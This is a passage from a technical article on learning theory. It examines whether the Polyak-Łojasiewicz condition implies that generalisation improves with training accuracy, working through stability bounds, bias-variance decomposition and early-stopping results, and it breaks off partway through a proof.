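# Does Generalisation Keep Improving with Training Accuracy? Curvature Conditions and the Bias-Variance Trade-off

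## What do training error, test error and curvature mean here?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to a finite set of examples so that it can predict well on new ones. Statisticians have long warned of overfitting, in which a model fits its training set so closely that it reproduces accidents of that set and its predictions on new data get worse. Some theorems in learning theory appear to rule this out. They seem to imply that if the training objective satisfies a certain curvature condition, usually the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, more accurate training never makes predictions on new data worse. Lei and Ying (2021), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Learning with Gradient-Dominated Objective Functions*, write that "generalization would always improve as we increase the training accuracy". Li, Tang and Liu (2021), in *Improved Learning Rates for Stochastic Optimization*,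 draw the same conclusion for stochastic gradient descent, the field's standard training algorithm, provided that the training set is large enough.

"Generalisation" stands for two different quantities in this literature, so this result and an earlier, much-cited one can both hold even though they seem opposed. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) proved that models trained with few steps of stochastic gradient descent have a vanishing "generalization error", and concluded that shorter training has benefits beyond saving time.

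### Risks and gaps

Take a training set S of n independent examples z_1, …, z_n, all from the same distribution. The model has d adjustable parameters, which together form a vector w, and f(w; z) is its loss on the example z, a number that is never negative. For a model that predicts house prices, z is one house with its price, and the loss might be the squared difference between the predicted price and the real one. Two averages of this loss matter:

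Population risk: F(w) = E f(w; z), the expected loss on a fresh example z.

Empirical risk: F_S(w) = (1/n) Σ f(w; z_i), the average loss on the training set.

The population risk cannot be computed because the distribution is unknown, but the test error, which is the average loss on examples held back from training, estimates it. The training algorithm uses only the empirical risk. If F̂_S is the lowest value that the empirical risk can reach, the optimisation error F_S(w) − F̂_S measures how far training still is from the best possible fit. "Error" here means the loss that the algorithm minimises, not a classifier's share of wrong answers, which need not rise or fall with the loss.

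Let w* be the best model in the class for the population, and w_S the model that training on S produces. The excess risk F(w_S) − F(w*) is the price of having learned from a sample. Adding and subtracting a few terms splits it up exactly:

excess risk = [F_S(w_S) − F̂_S] + [F(w_S) − F_S(w_S)] − [F_S(w*) − F̂_S] + [F_S(w*) − F(w*)].

The first bracket is the optimisation error. The second, F(w_S) − F_S(w_S), is the generalisation gap, which Lei and Ying call the estimation error. F_S(w*) − F̂_S is never negative, and F_S(w*) − F(w*) averages to zero over training sets because w* does not depend on the sample. In expectation, the excess risk is therefore at most the optimisation error plus the generalisation gap. The two brackets containing w* do not change during training, so the population risk keeps falling as long as the optimisation error shrinks faster than the gap widens.

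"Generalisation improves" can mean that the gap between training and test error shrinks or that the test error falls. If a model's training error drops from 0.30 to 0.02 while its test error drops from 0.35 to 0.20, the gap more than triples, from 0.05 to 0.18, but the model is better. A model whose parameters are fixed before the data arrive has an expected gap of zero, but it is useless. Hardt and colleagues bound the gap, as do Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017) in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, who define it as the absolute difference between the empirical and population risks. Lei and Ying, and Li and colleagues, make their strongest statements about the excess risk, which also matters to a practitioner deciding when to stop training. The question from here on is whether the population risk falls. Overfitting will mean that the population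 risk rises as the model fits the training data more closely, so a wide gap alone does not count.

### Four conditions on the shape of the objective

Smoothness limits how fast the slope can change. The loss is L-smooth if, for every example z and all parameter vectors w and v,

‖∇f(w; z) − ∇f(v; z)‖ ≤ L‖w − v‖.

The average F_S inherits the property. It follows that F_S never rises above a parabola of curvature L that touches it at w:

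F_S(v) ≤ F_S(w) + ⟨∇F_S(w), v − w⟩ + (L/2)‖v − w‖².

Strong convexity is the mirror image, a parabola underneath. For some μ > 0 and all w and v,

F_S(v) ≥ F_S(w) + ⟨∇F_S(w), v − w⟩ + (μ/2)‖v − w‖².

The objective is then bowl-shaped, with exactly one minimiser. Textbook proofs of fast training assume this, but most machine-learning objectives violate it. A model with more parameters than examples typically has surfaces of equally good solutions. Bassily, Belkin and Ma (2018) point out in *On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning* that such surfaces are incompatible with strict convexity and, in most circumstances, with any convexity.

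The PL inequality gives up the bowl and keeps one of its consequences:

½‖∇F_S(w)‖² ≥ μ(F_S(w) − F̂_S) for all w.

The inequality requires the objective to have a steep slope wherever it is far above its minimum value. It does not involve the position of a minimiser, so there may be one or infinitely many. Any point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum, because the left side of the inequality is zero there and the right side must therefore be zero too. This property is also called gradient dominance.

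Quadratic growth asks for less. With w_p standing for the minimiser nearest to w,

F_S(w) − F̂_S ≥ (μ/2)‖w − w_p‖².

The objective must climb with distance from the set of minimisers, but it may have dips on the way up.

For smooth functions the order of implication runs

strong convexity ⇒ PL ⇒ quadratic growth,

and the constant μ survives both steps. The first step takes one line: minimise both sides of the strong-convexity inequality over v, and the PL inequality drops out. For the second, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, look at the function g(w) = √(F_S(w) − F̂_S). Under PL its gradient has length at least √(μ/2) everywhere outside the set of minimisers. Someone who walks straight downhill on g therefore loses at least √(μ/2) in height per unit of distance, and reaches a minimiser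 after walking no further than g(w)/√(μ/2). The nearest minimiser cannot be further away than that, and squaring gives quadratic growth. The constant deserves some care. Early versions of the paper had a factor of one half missing, which Karimi and colleagues corrected in 2020. Lei and Ying, citing the 2016 version, use 2μ where μ/2 is right, a growth constant four times too large.

Neither implication reverses in general, but for convex functions PL and quadratic growth are equivalent up to the value of the constant. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2026), a retrospective by the same three researchers, puts ten such conditions in order. One of its examples, nicknamed the "toilet flush" function, satisfies PL even though the downhill direction can point away from the solution, and gradient descent still spirals in to the solution. The paper also reports recent results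 showing that a twice continuously differentiable PL function with a bounded set of minimisers is strongly convex near its solution. PL therefore departs from strong convexity mainly in functions whose set of minimisers is unbounded.

Papers differ in which function they apply the condition to. Lei and Ying place it on the empirical risk, in a version that averages over training sets. Li and colleagues place it on the population risk for some theorems, and on both risks for the theorem behind their statement about overfitting. Checking PL on each example separately is not enough, because a sum of two PL functions need not be PL.

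### A wavy valley and a flat-bottomed one

The standard non-convex example is the one-variable function x² + 3 sin² x. Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, varies between −4 and 8, so the curve repeatedly bends downward. Its slope, 2x + 3 sin 2x, is zero only where 2x = −3 sin 2x, which requires 2x to lie between −3 and 3. On that range sin 2x has the same sign as x, so the two sides can be equal only at x = 0. Karimi and colleagues give μ = 1/32 for this function, which is cautious, since direct calculation shows that the PL inequality still holds at μ = 0.17. They add that an analysis based on strong convexity near the minimum would not cover the interval from −1 to 1, whereas PL holds on the whole line.

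The property disappears when the waves are taller. The function x² + 10 sin² x never drops below x², so it has quadratic growth with μ = 2. But it also has a non-global minimum near x = 2.84, where its value is about 9, and gradient descent with small steps can get stuck there permanently.

Least squares shows the other freedom, many minimisers. Let the loss be ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)², where x is the vector of input features and y the label, and let C = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ be the empirical covariance matrix of the inputs (without centring). With w_p again the nearest minimiser, a short calculation gives

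F_S(w) − F̂_S = ½(w − w_p)ᵀC(w − w_p) and ∇F_S(w) = C(w − w_p).

The vector w − w_p has components c_j along the eigenvectors of C, whose eigenvalues are λ_j. The optimisation error is ½ Σ λ_j c_j², and half the squared gradient is ½ Σ λ_j² c_j². Directions with λ_j = 0 drop out of both sums. In every other direction, λ_j² is at least λ_j times the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. So PL holds, and μ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the empirical covariance. For linear models with other losses, Lei and Ying multiply this constant by the strong-convexity constant of the loss. In terms of the data matrix, μ is a squared singular value, as Bassily and colleagues state; the 2016 paper by Karimi and colleagues omits the square.

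When d exceeds n, the matrix C has rank at most n. At least d − n directions are then flat, and moving along them changes no prediction on the training set. Strong convexity therefore fails, but PL still holds.

Directions that are almost flat, unlike exactly flat ones, can lower the PL constant μ. Suppose a data set mistakenly contains the same thermometer reading twice, scaled to have mean square 1. The eigenvalues of C are 2 and 0, so μ = 2. Now suppose the copy is replaced with a reading from a second thermometer that has its own independent error of standard deviation 0.01. The zero eigenvalue becomes roughly 0.00005 and now counts as non-zero, so μ falls from 2 to 0.00005. If L is the largest eigenvalue of C, the condition number L/μ rises from 1 to about 40,000. When Karimi and colleagues presented their work in 2015, Francis Bach pointed out that the constant can be so small that,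 for any realistic number of steps, the PL guarantee is worse than the one from convexity alone. Saying that an objective satisfies PL is therefore a weak statement without the value of μ.

### Why PL makes training fast

Gradient descent with step size 1/L updates w_t to w_{t+1} = w_t − (1/L)∇F_S(w_t). We can derive the effect of the PL condition on the optimisation error in three lines.

1. Put the step into the smoothness inequality: F_S(w_{t+1}) ≤ F_S(w_t) − (1/2L)‖∇F_S(w_t)‖².
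2. Use PL to replace the squared gradient: F_S(w_{t+1}) ≤ F_S(w_t) − (μ/L)(F_S(w_t) − F̂_S).
3. Subtract F̂_S from both sides: F_S(w_{t+1}) − F̂_S ≤ (1 − μ/L)(F_S(w_t) − F̂_S).

Each step multiplies the optimisation error by at most 1 − μ/L, so T steps multiply it by at most (1 − μ/L)^T. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence, although the error falls exponentially. The factor 1 − μ/L is never negative, because line 1 also implies ‖∇F_S(w)‖² ≤ 2L(F_S(w) − F̂_S), which is compatible with PL only if μ ≤ L. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes at most about 7L/μ steps. A single step is enough with the duplicated thermometer reading, but with the two slightly different thermometers the upper bound is about 280,000 steps.

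Boris Polyak published this argument in 1963. The same year, Stanisław Łojasiewicz showed that every real-analytic function obeys an inequality of this type near its critical points, possibly with a different exponent. Karimi and colleagues mention a third paper from 1963, by Leżański, with a similar condition. In 2016 they gave the condition its present name and showed that, of the many substitutes for strong convexity then in use, PL and an equivalent "error bound" condition are the weakest that still guarantee linear convergence to a global minimum.

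Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example or a small batch per step, converges more slowly because its gradients are noisy. If the mean squared length of the single-example gradients stays below G², Karimi and colleagues bound the expected optimisation error after T steps by LG²/(2Tμ²), using suitably decreasing step sizes. In the retrospective they concede, as critics had pointed out, that this bound on the gradients is compatible with PL only on a bounded region, because PL makes the gradient grow without limit far from the minimisers. When a model can interpolate (fit every training example exactly), the noise vanishes near the solution, and Bassily and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent then regains exponential convergence.

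All of this concerns F_S. However fast the optimisation error shrinks, the calculation leaves the population risk untouched.

### Stability and the generalisation gap

Algorithmic stability links training error to test error. It describes how little the trained model's loss changes when one training example is replaced. Let S^(i) be the training set S with z_i replaced by a new example z̃_i from the same distribution. Training on S gives w_S, and training on S^(i) gives w_{S^(i)}.

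The two training sets have the same distribution, so E F(w_S) = E F(w_{S^(i)}). The model w_{S^(i)} has never met z_i, which makes z_i a fair test example for it: E F(w_{S^(i)}) = E f(w_{S^(i)}; z_i). The empirical risk of w_S is by definition the average of the losses f(w_S; z_i). Averaging over i and subtracting gives

E[F(w_S) − F_S(w_S)] = (1/n) Σ E[f(w_{S^(i)}; z_i) − f(w_S; z_i)].

The expected generalisation gap equals the average amount by which training on an example lowers the model's error on that example. This identity requires no assumptions about curvature, smoothness or the algorithm.

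For example, suppose the model is a single number w with loss ½(w − z)², and training runs to the end, so w_S is the average of the n training examples. If the examples have variance v, the expected loss on z_i is ½v(1 − 1/n) for a model trained on z_i and ½v(1 + 1/n) for a model trained on n other examples. The expected gap is the difference, v/n.

Researchers use several versions of stability, and the choice affects how strong a theorem they can prove. Uniform stability, which Hardt and colleagues use, goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff. It bounds the change in loss for the worst pair of neighbouring training sets and the worst test example. Charles and Papailiopoulos work mainly with pointwise hypothesis stability, which deletes an example instead of replacing it and averages the absolute change in the loss on that example. Lei and Ying need only the average on the right side of the identity.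 This is the least demanding of these measures, which is one reason their bound is sharper.

For a model that interpolates, every loss f(w_S; z_i) is zero. The right side of the identity is then the expected loss on examples the model has not seen, so the gap equals the population risk.

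## Why is closer fitting expected to harm prediction?

Statisticians usually explain overfitting in terms of bias and variance. Suppose many people each collect their own training set and train the same kind of model on it. Bias is the error left in the average of their predictions, and variance measures how much the predictions differ from person to person. Fitting more closely lowers the bias, but it also makes each model depend more on chance features of its own sample, which raises the variance. Optimisation researchers give a similar warning based on algorithmic stability, because the resulting bounds on the generalisation gap grow with the number of training steps.

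### Bias and variance

Let h_S(x) be the prediction at input x of a model trained on S, and let m(x) = E[y | x] be the average label at that input. Under squared loss, m(x) is the best possible prediction. For a fresh example at x,

E(y − h_S(x))² = E(y − m(x))² + E(h_S(x) − m(x))².

The cross term vanishes because y − m(x) averages to zero and is independent of the training set. E(y − m(x))² is the label noise, the part of the labels that no model could predict from the inputs. To split the remaining term, write h̄(x) for the average of h_S(x) over training sets. The difference h_S(x) − h̄(x) averages to zero, and h̄(x) − m(x) does not depend on S, so their product drops out too. The result is

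expected squared error at x = label noise + [h̄(x) − m(x)]² + E[h_S(x) − h̄(x)]²,

that is, noise plus squared bias plus variance.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, give the classical account of why closer fitting can harm a neural network's predictions. They illustrate the extremes of bias and variance by fitting a curve to noisy points. A curve that passes through every point has no bias at the training inputs, but its variance there equals the variance of the noise. A curve chosen before seeing any data has no variance and most likely a large bias.

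The decomposition is an identity, so it holds for every training method, but it doesn't determine how bias and variance change when the method changes. The trade-off is the further claim that whatever lowers the bias tends to raise the variance. Geman and colleagues say only that there is "often a tradeoff", and it is easy to find cases where it occurs and cases where it doesn't.

Take the one-number model from the previous section, with loss ½(w − z)², and let the examples have mean m and variance v. Gradient descent starts at w_0 and uses a step size η below 1. After T steps it has reached

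w_T = q w_0 + (1 − q) z̄, with q = (1 − η)^T,

where z̄ is the average of the training examples. As training proceeds, q falls from 1 towards 0. The squared bias q²(w_0 − m)² shrinks and the variance (1 − q)²v/n grows, just as the trade-off predicts. Now let the starting point be random, with variance s² around w_0, as it is in neural networks. The variance gains a term q²s², so it begins at s² and ends at v/n. Whenever s² is the larger of the two, training from start to finish lowers both bias and variance.

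### Model size and training time

The two ways to fit a training set more closely are to use a larger model and to train the same model for longer. Geman and colleagues tried both.

To study model size, they used a task with two input variables and two classes separated by a sine curve. They trained networks of each size on 100 separate sets of 100 examples and measured bias and variance directly. Bias fell and variance rose as they added hidden units, the network's internal computing elements. The best size depended on the noise in the labels. The largest network, with 15 hidden units, predicted best when the curve determined every label, but a network with a single hidden unit predicted best when they blurred the boundary so that labels near it were partly random.

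The experiment on training time used 1,200 handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels, and flipped each pixel with probability 0.2 to make the task harder. A network with four hidden units trained on 200 digits at a time. Its error on held-out digits was lowest after about 100 iterations and then rose, although the fit to the training digits kept improving. Bias fell steadily throughout while variance rose. This is overfitting in the strict sense, and the network was small even by the standards of the time, with 1,078 weights to fit 2,000 target values, ten for each digit.

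The two effects are hard to separate. When Geman and colleagues compared network sizes on the digits, they stopped training each network at the point where it performed best. Variance mostly rose with size but fell for the largest networks, and they attributed this fall to incomplete training. Much larger models have since shown a similar fall too clear to dismiss, in the phenomenon known as double descent.

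Standard accounts still warn that both larger models and longer training can cause overfitting. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, lists optimising for too long and leaving the model class unrestricted as two causes. The curvature theorems concern only training time, since they hold the model and the training set fixed and let the optimisation error shrink. Even if the theorems are correct and more training steps do no harm, a larger model could still predict worse.

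### Wasted effort

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give a milder reason for not training to the end. They compare the trained model with the best conceivable predictor and divide the shortfall into three parts. The approximation error is the price of a limited model class. The estimation error is the price of minimising the empirical risk instead of the population risk. The last part is the difference in population risk between the model at which training stops and the exact minimiser of F_S. They bound it through a tolerance ρ, which is the optimisation error in the terms used here. For a family of models with d linear parameters, the expected shortfall is at most a constant times

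approximation error + ((d/n) log(n/d))^α + ρ,

where α lies between ½ and 1 depending on the problem.

Once ρ is well below the middle term, reducing it further helps little. With 100 parameters, a million examples and α = 1, the middle term is about 0.0009. Cutting ρ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹² triples the number of gradient-descent steps but lowers the sum of the last two terms by only a tenth. The time is better used to process more data. Bottou and Bousquet conclude that when computing time is the limit, stochastic gradient descent learns best despite being the worst optimiser of those they compare, because the computation needed for each step does not depend on n. When data are the limit, they assume training continues until ρ is negligible.

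This argument gives no reason to expect extra accuracy to be harmful. The middle term comes from uniform convergence, a bound on |F(w) − F_S(w)| that covers every model in the class. The bound does not depend on the number of training steps, so it cannot show whether the gap widens during training. Overfitting would make the third part of the decomposition negative, meaning that the half-trained model predicts better than the exact minimiser, and an upper bound cannot show that.

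### Why the stability bound grows with training

A theory of overfitting during training needs a bound that depends on the number of steps, and stability provides one. Stability describes the effect of changing one training example, while variance describes the effect of changing the whole training set. The two are closely related. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the variance of a prediction is at most n/2 times its mean squared change when one of the n training examples is replaced.

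Hardt and colleagues compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent, one on S and one on S^(i), which is S with one example replaced. Both runs start at the same point and draw the same sequence of positions in the training set. Let δ_t be the distance between their parameter vectors after t steps. If no single-example gradient has norm greater than G, the losses of the two final models differ by at most Gδ_T on any test example, so a bound on the expected distance also bounds the expected difference in loss.

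With probability 1/n, a step of size η uses the example that differs between the training sets. Each run then moves by at most ηG, which can add up to 2ηG to the distance between the two runs. Otherwise both runs take a gradient step on the same function, and the change in distance depends on its curvature. In one dimension, if the slope changes at an average rate h between the two points, the step turns a distance δ into |1 − ηh|δ. Smoothness keeps h between −L and L.

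For a convex loss, h is never negative, so with η ≤ 2/L a step on an example that both runs share cannot increase the distance between them. The expected distance grows only through the differing example, by at most 2ηG/n per step. Summing over T steps and multiplying by G gives a gap of at most 2G²ηT/n.

Strong convexity makes h at least μ. With η ≤ 1/L, each shared step now shrinks the distance by a factor of at least 1 − ημ, and

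E δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ημ) E δ_t + 2ηG/n.

The shrinkage grows with the distance, while the addition stays constant. The two cancel at 2G/(μn). The expected distance never exceeds this value, so the gap stays below 2G²/(μn) however long training lasts. The convex bound reaches the same level after 1/(ημ) steps and keeps rising.

Without convexity, h can be as low as −L, and a shared step can stretch the distance by a factor of 1 + ηL. At a constant step size, the bound would then grow exponentially. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by shrinking the step size like c/t, which turns exponential growth into a power of T. They also use the fact that the runs are identical until the differing example first comes up, which happens by step t_0 with probability at most t_0/n. For losses between 0 and 1, the best choice of t_0 gives a bound on the gap of order T^(cL/(1+cL))/n.

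| Loss on each example | Step size | Largest stretch in a shared step | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | η ≤ 2/L | 1 | 2G²ηT/n |
| μ-strongly convex | η ≤ 1/L | 1 − ημ | 2G²/(μn) |
| Non-convex | at most c/t | 1 + cL/t | order T^(cL/(1+cL))/n |

With c = 1/L, the non-convex bound grows like √T, while a convex loss with the same shrinking steps would give growth like 1 + log T. After a million steps, √T is 1,000 and 1 + log T is about 15, which gives some idea of how much the bound in this proof weakens without convexity. Full gradient descent uses every example at every step, so the two runs separate immediately, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove useful stability for it on non-convex losses.

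The argument that seems to show longer training is safe in the strongly convex case does not carry over to PL, although the PL theorems are in a sense an attempt to extend that case. The argument needs the loss on every single example to be strongly convex, but the squared loss of a linear model on one example is curved only along that example's input vector. Hardt and colleagues obtain strong convexity by adding a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which changes the objective and generally loosens the fit. Two runs can also separate along the flat directions that PL allows, where h is zero, and never come back together.

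Even for convex losses, the number of steps is not quite the right measure of training time. The convex bound depends on the product ηT, the total step length, so smaller steps can offset a longer run. Hardt and colleagues choose the step size to suit T and average the parameters over the run. If D bounds the distance from the starting point to a minimiser of the empirical risk, they find

expected excess risk ≤ (DG/√n) √((n + 2T)/T).

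The factor multiplying DG/√n is √3 after one pass through the data (T = n) and falls towards √2 as T grows. The bound never rises with T because the chosen step sizes keep ηT below D√n/(√2 G).

Experiments by Hardt and colleagues partly support this account. They trained pairs of neural networks on data sets that differed in one example, using the same random seed. On the image collection CIFAR-10, halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, and the gap rose and fell with the distance between the two networks. But the distance grew more slowly than linearly in settings where the theory allows exponential growth, and Hardt and colleagues call their bounds pessimistic.

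### Faster training, lower stability

Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, ask whether an algorithm can be both fast and stable. For full gradient descent on convex losses with η ≤ 1/L, they obtain the same bound as for the stochastic version:

expected gap ≤ 2ηG²T/n.

Replacing one example changes the full gradient by at most 2G/n, and these changes accumulate step by step. For strongly convex losses, the bound levels off at 4G²/(μn).

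They also show that a linear loss attains the convex stability bound, so no tighter bound can hold for all convex losses. Let the loss be ⟨w, z⟩ plus a constant large enough to keep it positive during training, and let z have mean zero and mean squared length v. Every model then has the same population risk. Gradient descent from the origin reaches w_T = −ηT z̄, where the empirical risk is lower than the population risk by ηTv/n on average. This gap grows in proportion to T, the fastest rate the bound allows, even though the population risk stays constant.

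The trade-off theorem starts from the previous section's inequality, which says that the expected excess risk is at most the optimisation error plus the gap, and replaces the gap with a stability bound. On a parameter region of diameter R, no method can guarantee an excess risk below order R²L/√n across all L-smooth convex losses and all distributions. For any iterative algorithm, after any number of steps, the worst-case optimisation error and the worst-case stability must therefore add up to at least that much. If the optimisation error drops below this level quickly, the stability has to deteriorate just as quickly.

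Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which adds momentum to gradient descent, trades stability for faster optimisation. Its optimisation error after T steps falls like 1/T², compared with 1/T for plain gradient descent. Chen and colleagues prove that for quadratic losses and n training examples, its stability bound grows like T²/n, compared with T/n. Balancing the two terms gives a stopping time of order √n for gradient descent and n^(1/4) for the accelerated method. With 10,000 examples and constants ignored, that is 100 steps and 10 steps. Both methods reach a bound of order 1/√n, so acceleration saves computing time without improving the guarantee, and its bound worsens faster if training continues past the stopping time.

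Chen and colleagues turn this into a rule for early stopping: train until the optimisation error is about as small as the stability bound. For gradient descent on a convex loss, with D the distance from the starting point to a minimiser, the bound to minimise is

2D²/(ηT) + 2ηG²T/n.

The two terms are equal at T = D√n/(ηG), where each is 2DG/√n. (The paper's formula puts the distance D in the denominator, which does not balance the terms.) With D = G = η = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.04 at 100 steps and about 0.2 at both 10 and 1,000 steps. Under strong convexity, the same rule gives no reason to avoid stopping late, because the optimisation error falls exponentially and the other term never exceeds 4G²/(μn).

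The rule is more reliable the more closely the bound follows the real test error. Chen and colleagues simulated logistic regression, a standard convex method for classification, with 2,000 examples. With 20 parameters, the optimisation error dominated and the test error fell with it. With 200 parameters, the accelerated method's test error diverged from its training error, and the sum of optimisation error and measured stability followed the test curve well, which favoured stopping early. However, they estimated stability from the runs, and this estimate levelled off late in training while the theoretical bound kept rising. The trade-off theorem cannot resolve this difference because it concerns worst cases over a class of problems, and on any particular problem both the optimisation error and the instability may be small.

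### Objectives with no curvature condition

Li and colleagues give a bound for general non-convex objectives that has the same shape. They study a stochastic version of Nesterov's method whose step sizes shrink like t^(−1/2), and they assume smoothness and limits on the gradient noise but no curvature condition. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is

T^(−1/2) + T^(1/2) d/n.

The optimisation term T^(−1/2) falls as training continues, and the statistical term T^(1/2) d/n rises. They are equal at T = n/d, where each is √(d/n). With a million examples and 100 parameters, the best stopping time is 10,000 steps and the bound is 0.02. After a million steps, the optimisation term is only 0.001 but the statistical term is 0.1, so the bound is about five times as large.

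The exponent ½ in the statistical term comes from how far the parameters can move. The step sizes add up to about √T, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squared distance from the start is at most that sum times Σ η_t‖g_t‖², where g_t is the gradient at step t. By optimisation theory, the second sum stays almost constant, so the squared distance grows no faster than about √T. Across a region of radius r, the gradients of the empirical and population risks can differ by roughly Lr√(d/n). Squaring this and substituting r² = √T gives T^(1/2) d/n. As with convex losses, the guarantee weakens because longer training lets the parameters move further, into regions where the two gradients can differ more.

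For a model with more parameters than examples, the balance gives a stopping time of n/d, which is less than one step, and the statistical term exceeds 1 from the start. The bound is therefore not useful for deciding when to stop training such a model.

It also bounds the squared length of the population gradient, ‖∇F(w_t)‖², averaged over the run, rather than the test error. On a non-convex objective, a small gradient may mean only that training has settled at a poor local minimum or a saddle point. The PL inequality on the population risk rules this out, and when the empirical risk also satisfies PL, Li and colleagues' bound no longer contains a term that rises with T.

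## How does the PL inequality tie test error to training error?

The stability bounds in the previous section follow two training runs step by step, and most of them grow with the number of steps. With the PL inequality, we can bound stability by looking only at where training ends. If each run ends close to a minimiser of its empirical risk, replacing a training example can change the loss in only two ways. The run may stop short of its minimiser, or the minimisers of the two data sets may fit the example differently. More training reduces the shortfall, and the PL inequality limits the difference between the minimisers.

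### Stability from convergence alone

Charles and Papailiopoulos use this idea to prove a stability result that covers every training algorithm at once. They assume that the empirical risk satisfies PL with the same μ for every training set and that no single-example gradient has norm greater than G. If the algorithm always reaches an optimisation error of at most ε, deleting z_i from the training set changes the loss on z_i, on average, by at most

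2G²/(μ(n − 1)) + a constant times G√(ε/μ).

This is a bound on pointwise hypothesis stability. The algorithm affects it only through ε, so the step size, the batch size and the number of steps do not appear in the bound.

The proof compares w_S, the model trained on S, with the model trained without z_i in three steps. Let w_p be the minimiser of F_S nearest to w_S. Let F_{S∖i} be the empirical risk without z_i, and let u be its minimiser nearest to the model trained without z_i. By quadratic growth, w_S is within √(2ε/μ) of w_p, so their losses on z_i differ by at most G√(2ε/μ). The same argument bounds the difference in loss between u and the model trained without z_i.

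The stage from w_p to u needs a different argument, because the two minimisers may lie far apart along a flat valley. Charles and Papailiopoulos write the loss on z_i as a difference between two empirical risks:

f(w; z_i) = nF_S(w) − (n − 1)F_{S∖i}(w).

The gradient of F_{S∖i} is zero at u, so the gradient of F_S there is just ∇f(u; z_i)/n, with length at most G/n. By PL, F_S(u) exceeds F̂_S by at most G²/(2μn²). Similarly, F_{S∖i}(w_p) exceeds the minimum of F_{S∖i} by at most G²/(2μ(n − 1)²). Multiplying these gaps by n and n − 1 respectively and adding them gives at most G²/(μ(n − 1)). The published constant is twice as large because the proof drops the factor ½ from the PL inequality. PL squares the gradient norm, so one example's order 1/n contribution to the gradient produces a gap in empirical risk of order 1/n², which becomes order 1/n after multiplying by n.

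Quadratic growth without PL gives a weaker bound. Charles and Papailiopoulos also assume that every minimiser fits its training set exactly and that no loss exceeds some constant c. A model that fits all but one of the n examples in S exactly therefore has an empirical risk of at most c/n on S. Quadratic growth places this model within √(2c/(μn)) of a minimiser of F_S, and the gradient bound limits how much the loss can change over that distance. The published bound for exact minimisers is 2G√(c/(μn)). With G = c = μ = 1 and 10,000 examples, it equals 0.02, compared with 0.0002 under PL.

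Uniform stability is harder to obtain because it has to hold for every test example. The difference of empirical risks gives the loss only on z_i, so the proof has to bound the distance between the minimisers. Charles and Papailiopoulos therefore assume that the minimiser that training approaches on S is the minimiser of F_S closest to the one it approaches on the neighbouring data set. By PL, the two are then within 2G/(μn) of each other. The resulting uniform stability is 2G²/(μn) plus the optimisation term. For exact minimisers, this is the level that Hardt and colleagues found for strongly convex losses. The assumption holds when the minimiser is unique and generally fails when there are infinitely many, and Charles and Papailiopoulos call it "extremely strict". They suggest that regularisation might select minimisers that satisfy the assumption, but leave open how to do this for general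 non-convex losses.

They also show that without PL, an algorithm can converge without being stable. In their example, a model with one parameter w predicts the label (wx)² + wx and has squared loss. The average loss over two chosen data points has two valleys of different depth, with a hump between them near w = 0.598. Two data sets differ only in one further point, which tilts the top of the hump slightly to the left in one set and to the right in the other. Full gradient descent started near the top then ends in a different valley for each data set, and the losses on some test point differ by at least ½, however large n is. PL rules this out because the bottom of the shallower valley would have to be a global minimum. Stochastic gradient descent with step size 1 is stable here because its first step almost always uses a point that both data sets contain, which moves both runs off the hump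 in the same direction.

### Lei and Ying's theorem

Lei and Ying replace the gradient bound G with smoothness. They assume that the loss on each example is non-negative and L-smooth and that the empirical risk satisfies PL on average over training sets. Their main theorem states that if L ≤ nμ/4, then for any algorithm

E[F(w_S) − F̂_S] ≤ 16L E[F̂_S]/(nμ) + L E[F_S(w_S) − F̂_S]/(2μ).

The term with n in the denominator arises because the sample is finite, so we can call it the sampling term. The other is the optimisation term, which shrinks as training becomes more accurate.

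The optimisation term is too small as printed, because the proof uses the quadratic-growth constant that is four times too large. A simple case shows the problem. Let the loss be (μ/2)‖w‖² for every example. Then L = μ, the population and empirical risks are the same function, and the minimum is zero. The printed inequality would make F(w_S) at most half of itself. With the right growth constant, the proof gives

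E[F(w_S) − F̂_S] ≤ 16L E[F̂_S]/(nμ) + 2L E[F_S(w_S) − F̂_S]/μ.

The correction changes no rate, but it matters for numerical examples, so the calculations below use the corrected form.

### The proof, step by step

Let S^(i) be S with z_i replaced by z̃_i. Let w_p again be the minimiser of F_S nearest to w_S, and let w_p^(i) be the minimiser of F_{S^(i)} nearest to w_{S^(i)}.

1. *Reduce the problem to minimisers.* Lei and Ying begin with the stability identity, which expresses the expected gap as the average of E[f(w_{S^(i)}; z_i) − f(w_S; z_i)]. They insert the losses of the two minimisers between these terms. The parts that involve the trained models add up to E[F(w_S) − F(w_p)] + E[F̂_S − F_S(w_S)] and cancel against the gap, which leaves

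 E[F(w_p) − F̂_S] = (1/n) Σ E[f(w_p^(i); z_i) − f(w_p; z_i)].

2. *Apply PL to the neighbouring data set's minimiser.* The sets S and S^(i) differ in one example, so f(w; z_i) − f(w; z̃_i) = n[F_S(w) − F_{S^(i)}(w)] for any w. Setting w = w_p^(i) and using the symmetry between z_i and z̃_i turns each term of the sum into n E[F_S(w_p^(i)) − F̂_S]. By PL, this is at most (n/2μ) E‖∇F_S(w_p^(i))‖².

3. *Use smoothness to bound the gradient.* Since the gradient of F_{S^(i)} vanishes at w_p^(i),

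 ∇F_S(w_p^(i)) = [∇f(w_p^(i); z_i) − ∇f(w_p^(i); z̃_i)]/n.

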